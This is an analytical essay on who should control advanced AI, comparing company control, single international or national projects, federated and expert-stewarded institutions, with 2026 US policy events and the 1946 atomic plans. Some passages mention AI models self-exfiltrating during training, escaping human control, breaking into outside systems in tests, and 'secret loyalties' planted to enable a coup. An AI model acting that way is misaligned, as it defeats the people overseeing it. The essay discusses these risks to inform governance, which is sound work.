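# Federated and Expert-Stewarded Institutions as Alternatives to Centralised Control of Advanced AI

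## Who controls advanced AI now, and what the alternatives mean

Control of advanced AI is the power to decide who may build, release and use the most capable AI systems. In the United States a few companies hold most of that power, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Few others can afford to make frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, proposes to define a frontier developer as anyone with a model that took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and says only a handful of models on the market meet that threshold. The largest cloud companies will spend an estimated $700 billion on new infrastructure this year, according to the political scientist Allison Stanger. In *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026), she argues that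 these firms are in effect writing a constitution without citizens.

Governments hold a growing share of the control. In China, the Cyberspace Administration reviews models before they reach the public. Congress has not created a regulator for frontier models, so the US government has acted through export controls, classified tests and voluntary pledges. Some people propose concentrating control further, in a single project or global overseer. Others propose dividing it among states, evaluators or communities, or giving it to boards of experts.

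### Three meanings of centralised control

Almost everyone in this debate opposes "centralised control", but they mean different things by it. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, was rejecting global governance when he told an audience in New Delhi that AI could not thrive under "bureaucracies and centralized control", as Common Dreams reported. Stanger applies the same word to the companies and to the secret rulebook that Kratsios's government has since drawn up. Centralised control can mean that one body builds advanced AI, decides what others may build or release, or decides who may use a model. A design can disperse one of these powers while concentrating another.

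Development of advanced AI can be fully centralised while its use is almost uncontrolled. For example, a government could pool a country's chips and researchers in one project and forbid all rivals, leaving a single developer. If that project then published its model's weights (the trained parameters), anyone with suitable hardware could run or alter the model.

Under a licensing body, by contrast, any number of companies could build advanced AI, but one office could stop each of them. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy statements of five companies. In 2023, Microsoft proposed a new regulator that would license models for deployment and data centres for training. Anthropic wants an agency with the power to block a release that carries a significant risk of catastrophe. Google prefers that developers certify themselves to an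 industry-funded body. OpenAI would build up the government's existing testing centre but leaves open whether it could halt a release. Meta rejects any review before release.

The last power is control over how AI is used, which a company can keep even when the AI runs on people's own computers. Stanger's example is a chip that NVIDIA and Microsoft announced in May, which can run a 120-billion-parameter model on a personal computer. Even if millions of people owned such computers, the AI agents on them may still run under permissions that one vendor wrote and can revise.

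Stanger calls the present architecture "centralized three times over", because the same firm trains the model, owns the infrastructure and rewrites the rules of access. The description fits Google better than Anthropic, which offers its restricted model to partners through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. But sharing the infrastructure has not weakened Anthropic's control over who gets access, which tends to support her larger point.

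### Federation, stewardship and the main designs

A federated institution is a body whose members keep their own authority but share some powers under agreed rules. The roughly 9,000 American public libraries work in approximately this way. Each is under local government, and they share catalogues and lend across systems without any company controlling the network. Stanger would build on these libraries, each of which could host a Kami, a small, bounded AI system that serves one community and is accountable to it. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and the Oxford researcher Caroline Green gave this kind of system its name.

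Expert stewardship is control held by people chosen for competence, who must use it for a stated purpose and not for their own gain. A trustee is a familiar example. Federation concerns how many centres of decision there are, while stewardship concerns the terms on which anyone holds power, so an institution can have both or have either without the other. For example, a single board of experts ruling every laboratory would be stewardship without federation, while a league of states that each pursued its own advantage would be federated but not stewarded.

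The table simplifies the main designs, and actual proposals vary within each row. The entry for a supervised standards body follows Thomas, who proposes that an industry-funded body write binding rules under a government agency. The entry for community-run systems follows Stanger. *Advanced AI governance*, an earlier literature review, also treats licensing regimes, international research hubs and new international institutions as separate kinds of proposal.

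| Design | Who builds | Who approves release | Who has access | Who can remove the controllers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present US arrangement | A few companies | Each company, with occasional government intervention | Customers the company accepts | Each company's directors and voting shareholders |
| Single project | One national or international body | The same body | Whoever that body admits | The founding government or governments |
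| Supervised standards body | Private developers | The body, under rules its supervisor has approved | Customers of developers whose models pass | For board members, only the board |
| Trust or foundation over a company | That company | Its directors, whom the trustees may choose | The company's customers | Whoever the trust's charter names |
| Partnership of states | A joint programme | Member states, by agreed voting rules | Members first, others by agreement | Each member, for its own delegates |
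| Network of independent evaluators | Private developers | Developers or regulators, using several evaluators' findings | The developers' customers | Each evaluator's own governing body |
| Federation of community-run systems | Local institutions, on a small scale | Each institution's board | The local community, with identity checks for dangerous capabilities | The community the board serves |

Designs with similar aims differ in how they handle removal. Thomas would let only the board dismiss its members, to protect the rule-writers from the president, who can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will. This would also protect a board that had gone wrong. A Kami instead has a built-in end date, so its mandate ends if the community does nothing.

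### Release and access decisions in 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had no plans to make its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. The model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and Anthropic feared what attackers would do with it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven outside launch partners, among them Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. These partners and organisations were to use the model to find and repair flaws before others could exploit them.

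Anthropic made this decision alone, relying only on a company's ordinary right to choose its customers. Maintainers of open-source software could apply for access, but applicants Anthropic refused could not appeal to any outside body. Stanger grants that withholding the model may have been responsible, but she objects that one private firm made such a large decision without public deliberation and without answering to anyone.

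Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that the company invited about 150 more organisations in June. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* explains that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and for most partners could affect more than 100 million people. That is a sensible test, but Anthropic both set it and decided who met it. The arrangement has some features of stewardship, since competent people were rationing a dangerous tool for a stated purpose. It falls short on private gain, because Anthropic pledged up to $100 million in free usage but would charge partners after that. In April the company also suggested that an independent body might eventually take over the work. In October it moved the Glasswing partners into one tier of its own three-tier access programme.

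The federal government's first general scheme came on June 2, in the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order requires agencies to develop a classified test of models' ability to attack computer systems, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. This period is tied to the first outside access, which can come well before a public launch. Officials may also help choose the partners, which is in tension with a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), in which the administration denied picking winners and losers.

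The president issued the order under his general constitutional and statutory powers, and participation is voluntary. In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray nevertheless saw a substantial new apparatus behind the voluntary form, pointing to the NSA's benchmarks and the government-managed review window. A developer would struggle to dispute a designation because the record is secret and the order contains no standard for designation, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) noted. The order's closing provisions also create no right enforceable in court. According to Stanger, officials circulated the detailed framework privately to a handful of companies in early August and will not publish it.

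Ten days after the order, the government imposed a much blunter restriction. On June 12 it directed Anthropic to suspend access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) makes clear that the directive did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic complied by switching the models off for every customer, presumably because it could not reliably sort users by nationality. This withdrew a product that it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

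The department relied on national security and export-control powers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the step as an escalation in the use of those powers to restrict foreigners' access to frontier models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complains that the letter gave no specific details of the concern, and describes no hearing or route of appeal. Anthropic believed the cause was a "jailbreak", a way round the model's safeguards, and judged it narrow because the technique had exposed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. This is one party's account of evidence that the government did not publish. Anthropic accepted that the state should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute.

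*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review. The White House had meanwhile put similar pressure on OpenAI, and Thomas writes that informal talks ended both episodes. Anthropic continued to limit access to Mythos after the government's restriction ended. It restored the model to a set of US organisations, and its notes in *Claude Mythos 5.2* show that it also kept the next version, Mythos 5.1, to a small vetted group.

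The June 2 order did not forbid this. Its disclaimer of mandatory licensing or preclearance provides only that the section on frontier models authorises no such requirement, and a later section preserves every power that agencies already have by law. The Commerce Department could therefore block the use of a model while the administration truthfully denied having a licensing regime.

By September several laboratories had disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. On September 29 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: each company should monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent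 external auditor, and give oversight to an independent committee of its board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

The accord rests on the signatories' consent and creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding" and its text leaves room for later legislation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The auditors' findings stay inside the company. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) objects that no public authority receives them. If a board reads a bad report and does nothing, nobody outside the company can appeal. Trump did suggest that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

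The government still had power over the companies, however. The morning after the signing, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer and competition law, revealed an investigation into several signatories. Austin (2026) connects the two events in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*. She argues that the accord appears to approve meetings between competitors that antitrust law might otherwise forbid, and that the administration can withdraw its approval if the companies coordinate in a way it dislikes, for instance by slowing down. If she is right, the pledge gives considerable leverage to officials but none to the public. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also planning a joint standards authority without government supervision.

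All these measures deal mainly with models that companies intend to release. On November 24 the news site Axios reported, drawing on more than two dozen sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI hold unreleased models so powerful that many employees doubt anyone can release them safely (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, sell narrower products with limited access, or stop training stronger ones. These accounts come from insiders, and outsiders cannot readily check how capable the models are.

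For now each company makes that choice itself, because it owns the model. The June order's 30-day window applies only when a developer plans to share a model and volunteers to take part. The September accord covers training, but its reports go to the company's board. Of the year's federal measures described here, only the June 12 directive had legal force inside a laboratory, and it depended on employees' nationality. Thomas's proposal would close this gap by requiring safety tests even for models that a developer keeps for its own use. Until such a rule exists, a company can use its strongest system without telling anyone who might object.

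## The case for a single project or a single overseer

A company that worries about its own strongest model still has a reason to keep developing it, because a rival may be close behind. Some people conclude that the world needs a single developer, or at least a single overseer, though the case for a single overseer is often not enough to justify a single developer. Both proposals usually concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people in every kind of thinking.

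### The premises and what they support

The first argument for a single project is that it would have no competitors pushing it to compromise on safety. Making a system safe takes time and computing power, and it can make the product less useful. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, call this burden a "safety tax". For example, direct access to the internet makes an AI system more capable and easier to sell, so a developer that withholds it for safety may lose customers to one that does not. Every developer might prefer that all of them accept this burden, but none wants to accept it alone. The paper argues from incentives and does not measure how much safety companies have actually given up.

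Having a single project could also reduce the risk of theft. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, and every extra holder gives thieves another way to get them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND Corporation report which found that it may be impossible to keep weights from a determined state without government help. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder has a 5 per cent chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. With six independent holders, the chance of at least one theft is about 26 per cent. This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of centralisation, because a single holder would be the target of every spy agency and so face a higher risk than each of the six.

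Some accidents would also harm people who had no part in taking the risk. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that losing control of an AI more powerful than humans would be irreversible and probably catastrophic. If so, everyone's safety depends on the least careful developer. A model may also become dangerous before any outsider can check it, by copying itself out of the company's hardware during training or by speeding up AI research beyond what people can monitor. For similar reasons, Hausenloy and colleagues think it is not enough to test a system after its developer has built it.

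Finally, central control could make cheating easier to detect. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) made this argument in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, also known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. They were advising the US State Department on how to prevent a nuclear arms race, and used uranium mining as an example. If every nation may mine for peaceful purposes, inspectors must work out what each nation intends to do with the ore. If only an international agency may mine, the opening of any other mine is itself a "red light". For AI, the equivalent would be a large training run anywhere outside the one permitted site.

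These premises do not all support the same conclusion. If one careless developer can harm everyone, somebody must be able to stop every developer. That supports a single overseer, but it gives the overseer no reason to build anything itself. The verification argument doesn't either, since a total ban on training such models is even easier to check than a ban with one exception. The theft argument supports having few holders with very good security, but a government could also protect several companies.

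The argument from competition comes closest to requiring a single developer. But an overseer could impose the same safety burden on every company, so a monopoly is necessary only if companies can cut corners in ways that inspectors would miss. The argument also fits a purely national project poorly, because such a project would end the rivalry between American companies but not the rivalry with China. In 2024, as Hastings-Woodhouse notes, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing" to AGI, which would centralise American development in order to speed it up.

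Advocates of a monopoly developer therefore need a reason to build the technology at all. The 1946 consultants thought that an agency which only policed others would soon know too little to recognise new dangers, and that it could not attract or keep good scientists. Hausenloy and colleagues add that safe AI could bring medicines and other discoveries.

### MAGIC, an exclusive facility

Under the 2023 MAGIC proposal, one international facility would be the only place allowed to develop advanced AI. A treaty would create it, and member states would outlaw all training runs elsewhere above a compute cap, which Hausenloy and colleagues suggest setting at 10^24 operations. That is a hundredth of the threshold Thomas uses to define a frontier developer, so the cap as written would now forbid models far below the frontier. Narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, could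 continue.

Enforcement would begin with cloud companies, which serve almost all AI developers and already track the size of training runs. Member states would order these companies to block runs above the cap, and would check one another's compliance. Because developers could also buy their own chips, members might keep a directory of advanced chips. Members would deny chips, designs and manufacturing equipment to countries that did not join or broke the rules. The paper also suggests a second, lower threshold. Runs between this threshold and the cap would be legal but subject to close monitoring and regular audits by the country concerned.

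Researchers at the facility would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, which was among the largest models at the time, and redesign them until they could prove the models were safe. They would then add capability slowly and stop if the proof failed. The paper concedes that there is little empirical evidence for the safer designs on which this plan depends.

Security would resemble that of a nuclear weapons programme. The machines would have no connection to the internet, and scientists would work in separate compartments and accept monitoring of their private lives. Anyone who leaked secrets could go to prison, and non-compete clauses would keep former staff out of similar projects. The paper suggests a neutral host such as Singapore.

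Any country could join the facility, and members would share the benefits. The first benefits would be scientific results such as medical treatments, because sharing them with another country costs almost nothing. If the facility later produced safe general-purpose systems, members would share the economic gains too. The research itself would be limited to a much smaller group, selected by the facility for expertise, after checks on security and conflicts of interest, and with as much international balance as those checks allowed.

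Hausenloy and colleagues say much less about who would run the facility. They describe a treaty, a selection process and a mechanism for sharing benefits, but no board, no voting rule and no procedure for removing a director. They also set aside whether states would agree to the ban, though they suggest that the United States and a few other countries could begin with national moratoriums. These are large gaps in a plan for a monopoly, because whoever ran the facility would hold power that nobody else could match.

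The paper acknowledges two other weaknesses more openly. The first is that a single group would probably make slower progress on safety than several groups with different approaches, so the paper allows for a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, which would be somewhat less secure. The second is that a cap on computation works only while computation is a good guide to capability. As developers learned to reach the same capability with less computation, the members would have to keep lowering the cap, which would ban more and more ordinary computing.

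### The atomic plans of 1946

Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, as a precedent. The American plan for atomic energy is a closer one, though they do not mention it. Five consultants wrote the plan, led by David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, and including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. They concluded that inspection alone could not stop nations from diverting material to bombs if those nations ran the plants themselves.

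*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, and would own the refineries, the stockpiles and the plants that make bomb material. It alone would do research on atomic explosives. Nations, universities and companies would keep the safer work, including research reactors and some power stations, and would lease their nuclear fuel from the Authority.

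The Authority's scientists, engineers and administrators would come from many countries. A UN body, perhaps the Security Council, would oversee them roughly as congressional committees oversee American agencies. The plan combined expert stewardship with political oversight, but the consultants left the details to international negotiation.

MAGIC would put everything on one site, whereas the 1946 plan deliberately spread its plants among nations. A host government could seize any plant on its soil, but *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* points out that other nations would then have their own plants to fall back on, and that the aggressor would need a year or more to make enough bombs to matter in a war. This safeguard does not carry over well to AI, because a government that seized a model's weights could run them at once on suitable hardware.

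The plan required major concessions from states. All of them would have to give up the legal right to mine uranium or make bomb material, admit the Authority's geologists, and accept plants they did not control on their territory. The United States would hand over its secrets and facilities in stages. It would also have to stop making bombs at some point, but the committee that forwarded the report by Barnard and colleagues stressed that the American government would choose when.

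Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal to the UN in June 1946, made changes that were harder for the Soviet Union to accept. According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and wanted to remove the Security Council veto on atomic matters. He also insisted on starting with a survey of Soviet resources, which would have made the Soviet Union reveal secrets before the United States gave up much, and he returned mining and refining to private industry. Delegates applauded the speech, but Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reported that many privately thought the veto clause "unrealistic".

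The Soviet Union replied with a plan to ban atomic weapons, destroy existing ones within three months and keep the veto. Only the United States had any, so it alone would have disarmed. On December 30 the UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted the American principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The vote achieved nothing without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the two powers' arsenals grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

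The campaign group ControlAI, in *Cold War to Code War*, attributes the failure to states' reluctance to give up sovereignty. Zaidi and Dafoe find many causes and call the failure overdetermined. Mistrust had been growing since early 1945, the two powers' interests clashed around the world, and by mid-1946 both were negotiating largely for propaganda. The quarrel over the veto probably made little difference, since the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war.

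Centralisers can take some encouragement from this history. A government with a monopoly on the most destructive weapon ever made officially proposed to give it up, and Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that proposals which normally look naive can become policy in a crisis. But they also list reasons to expect more difficulty with AI. Private companies do most of the development, the technology is already used throughout the economy, and AI activity is harder to verify than nuclear activity. The 1946 plan also depended on a technical mistake. It allowed nations to hold "denatured" nuclear fuel in the belief that they could not use it for weapons, but no such safe form exists. A cap on computation would fail in the same way if developers found a way to reach dangerous capabilities without exceeding it.

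### Safeguards for a single American project

A national project could start without a treaty. Hastings-Woodhouse considers what would happen if the US government took direct control of AGI development, perhaps by using the Defense Production Act to monopolise the computing power. Whether the act permits this is contested. She takes no position on whether centralisation would be a good idea, and asks how to make it less dangerous. Drawing on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safety features:

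1. Information escalation: technical staff would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever computing power grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a capability on a prepared list. Staff could also dissent anonymously through a representative, with legal protection for whistleblowers.
2. Pause protocols: work would stop at defined levels of risk. Either technical staff or leaders could call an emergency pause, and each new stage would require positive evidence of safety.
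3. Board oversight: Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or refuse major decisions, such as training a new model or widening a system's permissions.
4. Audit and risk monitoring: internal auditors would examine how the project managed its risks, and a separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint.
5. A geopolitics division: specialists would follow other countries' progress and prepare for crises, including theft of the weights, military threats and an attempt by insiders to seize power.
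6. A verification project: engineers would develop ways to check compliance with international limits on AI, for instance through controls inside the chips.
7. An automated research plan: the board would set limits on the authority of AI systems that did the project's own research, and oversight would increase as those systems sped up the work.

Hastings-Woodhouse cites CRITIC, a US system for urgent intelligence, as a precedent for emergency reports. In its first year, it cut the time for critical warnings to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The board is harder to set up but matters more, because a president in a hurry to beat China could ignore auditors' advice but would have to break the law to ignore the board's refusal.

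Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a project without enough caution and security may damage national security more than the status quo. She wants its leaders to remain willing to abandon rapid development if they find they cannot do it safely. That would be hard for an organisation whose purpose was to develop advanced AI first. With no competing American laboratory, few outsiders would be able to notice if the project continued when it should have stopped.

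### The Finland-Norway call

On September 21, 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched an appeal for international oversight that would leave development with many developers. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. It asks governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that every region has access to trusted evaluation. It also asks UN members to build on existing bodies and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

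The 22 original signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The day after the launch, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed the United States, China, Britain, Japan and India among the absent AI powers. *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (Perspektif, 2026) counted 26 countries by September 25, still without the United States or China. The institution would therefore begin with little authority over the leading developers, most of which are in those two countries.

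The institution would also differ greatly from a monopoly developer. The call does not propose that it build AI, own chips or forbid anyone to train a model, and companies would keep their models and continue to compete. States would meet when a capability crossed a threshold, but the call gives the institution no power to order a halt. It is closer to the inspection system that the 1946 consultants thought inadequate than to the Authority they wanted. But it would require much less of states, which would need only to accept that one country's careless developer can endanger the rest, and would keep the right to develop AI.

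On November 9, nine governments and nine companies signed Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a follow-up that cites the call. Britain, Japan, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI joined this time. The developers promised to maintain ways of shutting down their models, even during training and internal use. All the signatories committed to a common framework for evaluation, but they did not create an institution. They saw value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with sharing reports of serious incidents.

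## Power concentration, gatekeeping and stagnation: the arguments against central control

Even a secure and careful central body could become too powerful, give access to the wrong people, or hold back useful progress. Critics of central control often treat these worries as one, but they rest on different premises, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about the others. An appeals process, for instance, would help a company unfairly refused access to a model but would not prevent a coup.

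### Power concentration

The argument about power is that a single project would be far stronger than any of several competitors, that the rules meant to restrain it would probably not hold once it had that strength, and that its leaders could then do great and perhaps irreversible harm. If the gains in safety are too small to compensate, centralising is a mistake. Each of these steps needs support. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power alone does not show that catastrophe would follow, and that a critic must also explain why the available means of correction would fail.

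In a 2024 note for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar try to supply the missing steps. The note, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, defines centralising as merging all the Western AGI projects or shutting down all but the leader. This definition excludes approval rules for several developers, so their argument does not apply to the kind of oversight that Finland and Norway want.

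A single project would have no Western rivals pressuring it to rush. Davidson and Hadshar think this benefit is real but perhaps modest, because regulation could also slow a race between companies, and teams within one project might still compete. Rivalry can also improve safety, because it gives companies reason to scrutinise one another's systems, to publish safety research in order to look responsible, and to sell safer products if customers can tell the difference.

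Centralising American AI development might increase or reduce the US lead over China. Pooling computing power might increase it, and a country with a large lead can slow down without falling behind when its models become dangerous. But China might centralise in response, or try to obstruct the project by blockading Taiwan, and bureaucracy might slow the Americans down.

The effect of centralising on security is similarly uncertain. The advantage of having fewer targets would shrink if the project provoked attacks sooner, or if it was larger than the companies it replaced. In comments on the forum LessWrong, the authors imagine three companies with 100 employees each being replaced by a project with 1,000. They conclude that centralising would probably protect model weights more from less capable thieves than from China.

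Davidson and Hadshar are more confident that a single project would concentrate power, though not about how much. It would have more resources than any one of several competing projects, and nobody would be competing to sell advanced AI to everyone else. It would also grow closer to the government, because a president can be more deeply involved in one project than in several. The worst case is a coup, which the project's leaders could enable by giving its models "secret loyalties" (hidden biases towards the interests of a small group). Few outsiders would have the expertise to notice.

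Good design could reduce these dangers. Many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and the law could forbid the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media. But a government can reverse such rules, whereas a company with competitors must keep selling good products to survive. Davidson and Hadshar had seen no plan that would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own checks. The expert board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes has this weakness too, because it could refuse a training run but would need somebody else to enforce the refusal.

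Their best guess is that centralising is probably net bad, though they call the note rough and the answer very unclear. They would change their minds if, for example, only a single project could keep its weights safe or regulation could not restrain a race between companies. They also think that getting a good version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

The main objection in the comments is that the conclusion depends on a low probability of AI takeover, which Davidson and Hadshar did not model. Concentrated human power is a danger only if humans stay in control of the AI. If the first AGI is likely to escape control, the quality of the project that builds it matters much more than the number of projects. Davidson and Hadshar put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI with aims its makers did not intend) below 10 per cent.

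They reply that a much higher figure would not settle the question, because centralising might intensify the race with China and so make a takeover more likely, and because a human dictatorship is not obviously better than an AI one. This shows that the benefit is uncertain, but the estimate is still missing. Someone who thinks that takeover is likely, and that a central project could pause when companies could not, can accept everything the note says about power and still want a single project.

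Events since 2024 have also weakened part of the note's case, the prediction that competition would push developers to sell their best models widely. Anthropic and OpenAI compete, yet both reportedly hold much stronger models than the ones they sell. Having several projects may therefore do less for public access than predicted, although rivals can still watch for signs of misconduct.

Some critics object to a dominant project even if it never abuses its power, because everyone else would depend on its goodwill. It would also lose the ordinary pressure to consider people whose cooperation it no longer needed. The philosopher Philip Pettit similarly argues that a slave with a kind master is still not free.

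The argument would fail if somebody outside the project could reliably stop the project. Term limits for its leaders would help only if they were enforced. Letting member states leave with a copy of the weights would be a stronger check, because the project could hardly ignore them, but each copy would be another target for thieves. Davidson and Hadshar suggest dividing the work instead. A central body would do only the initial training and safety tests, and would have to share models close to its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them.

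Keeping several projects does not guarantee that power stays dispersed either, since one of them might automate its research and leave the others behind. To prevent this, Davidson and Hadshar would consider requiring the leading project to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model.

### Gatekeeping

The argument about gatekeeping applies even if nobody seizes power. Whoever decides access to a model must make judgements that outsiders cannot easily check, and usually has a stake in the result. If the people refused access have no alternative, they are bound by the gatekeeper's mistakes and preferences. Access will then tend to favour the gatekeeper and established firms, even when everyone involved is honest.

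In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) explains how ordinary incentives can lead an AI company to keep much better AI for itself than anyone else can use. Before it sells a new model, a company must build safeguards and interfaces, arrange secure hosting with its cloud partners and deal with its lawyers. It must also train the model for tasks that its own researchers do not need, such as designing slides. All this slows its work on the next model. The company may also expect to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling today's model, and it may fear a backlash if each release threatens more jobs.

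Patel proposes that no company may use a model to build its successor until the public has had access to it for at least 90 days. He answers the objection that some models are too dangerous to release by arguing that a model with such weak safeguards is even more dangerous when it is developing other AI. This argument is persuasive for models that might act against their makers, but less so for misuse. A model that a clever user could trick into helping with a bioweapon is a serious danger if the public can use it, but much less dangerous if access is limited to a few hundred vetted researchers.

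A gatekeeper can also price out smaller companies simply by being thorough. If a safety review cost $20 million, for example, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on the review, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half. Even if the reviewers treated every applicant identically, only large companies might be able to apply.

A monopoly developer could raise prices. One commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's note observed that competition between similar models keeps prices close to the cost of running them, whereas a single project with a large lead could charge far more. Davidson and Hadshar replied that such a project might sell weaker models at a high mark-up and keep the best ones for itself to entrench its position.

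There is often a good case for withholding knowledge, because details of a dangerous capability may help attackers. But if the evidence is secret, outsiders cannot tell a sound refusal from a mistaken or self-serving one. Anthropic made roughly this complaint about the June 12 directive. Competing companies, however, have their own reasons for secrecy. Another commenter pointed out that a company that learned how to prevent misalignment could not share the solution without giving valuable intellectual property to its competitors. Researchers inside a single project would not have that reason to hide it from one another.

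In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that the Trump administration was dictating who could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House said participation was voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed this. Previously, an organisation that Anthropic turned away could try OpenAI, which ran a similar programme. If the government must approve both companies' lists of users, one government refusal can shut an applicant out of both programmes.

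A competing approver would give developers a second chance after a rejection, but developers would look for the most lenient approver. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) calls this "forum shopping" and notes that it usually works best for the powerful. Rich countries, for example, moved intellectual property rules from one UN body to another and then to the World Trade Organization, over the protests of developing countries. Competing approvers are also a poor safeguard where one bad approval could cause a catastrophe, as with a model that could help start a pandemic. A single approver may be necessary in such cases. Published criteria, deadlines and an appeal to people with no stake in the outcome would at least make its errors easier to correct.

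### Stagnation

Progress depends on finding and correcting mistakes. A central body imposes its mistakes on everyone, and it may correct them slowly or never, so central control can cause a lasting loss of progress. The severity of the loss depends on whether the body delays good ideas, prevents people from trying them, or stops progress permanently.

Cihon and colleagues reviewed the history of international institutions and found that central ones are often slow to set up. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26 per cent. The trade round that began in 1986, with 125 parties, took 91 months to agree on a cut of 38 per cent. They expect AI to be a hard case, because a few states have much more at stake than the others and information is very unevenly distributed.

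Central institutions can also be brittle. Lobbyists have only one body to win over, and the features that keep it stable can prevent it from adapting. An ineffective body that survives may become a "blockade" against better ones. But fragmentation also has costs. The Montreal Protocol encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons to protect the ozone layer, although they are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to resolve the conflict. Cihon and colleagues warn that a badly designed central body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation", and conclude that design matters most.

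Delay is the least serious kind of stagnation, because society can still approve a good idea later. It may even be useful. When a commenter predicted that centralisation would slow AI progress massively, a co-author of the Forethought note accepted that this could give safety research more time, but did not want a bureaucracy that slowed everything indiscriminately.

Society loses more if the central body backs the wrong approach and nobody else may try another. The same commenter gave nuclear fusion as an example, arguing that researchers were learning quickly from many small projects in the 1960s until funders concentrated on large tokamaks (doughnut-shaped reactors). Others replied that fusion had to wait for better magnets and electronics. The example is weak evidence because nobody knows whether the neglected designs would have worked.

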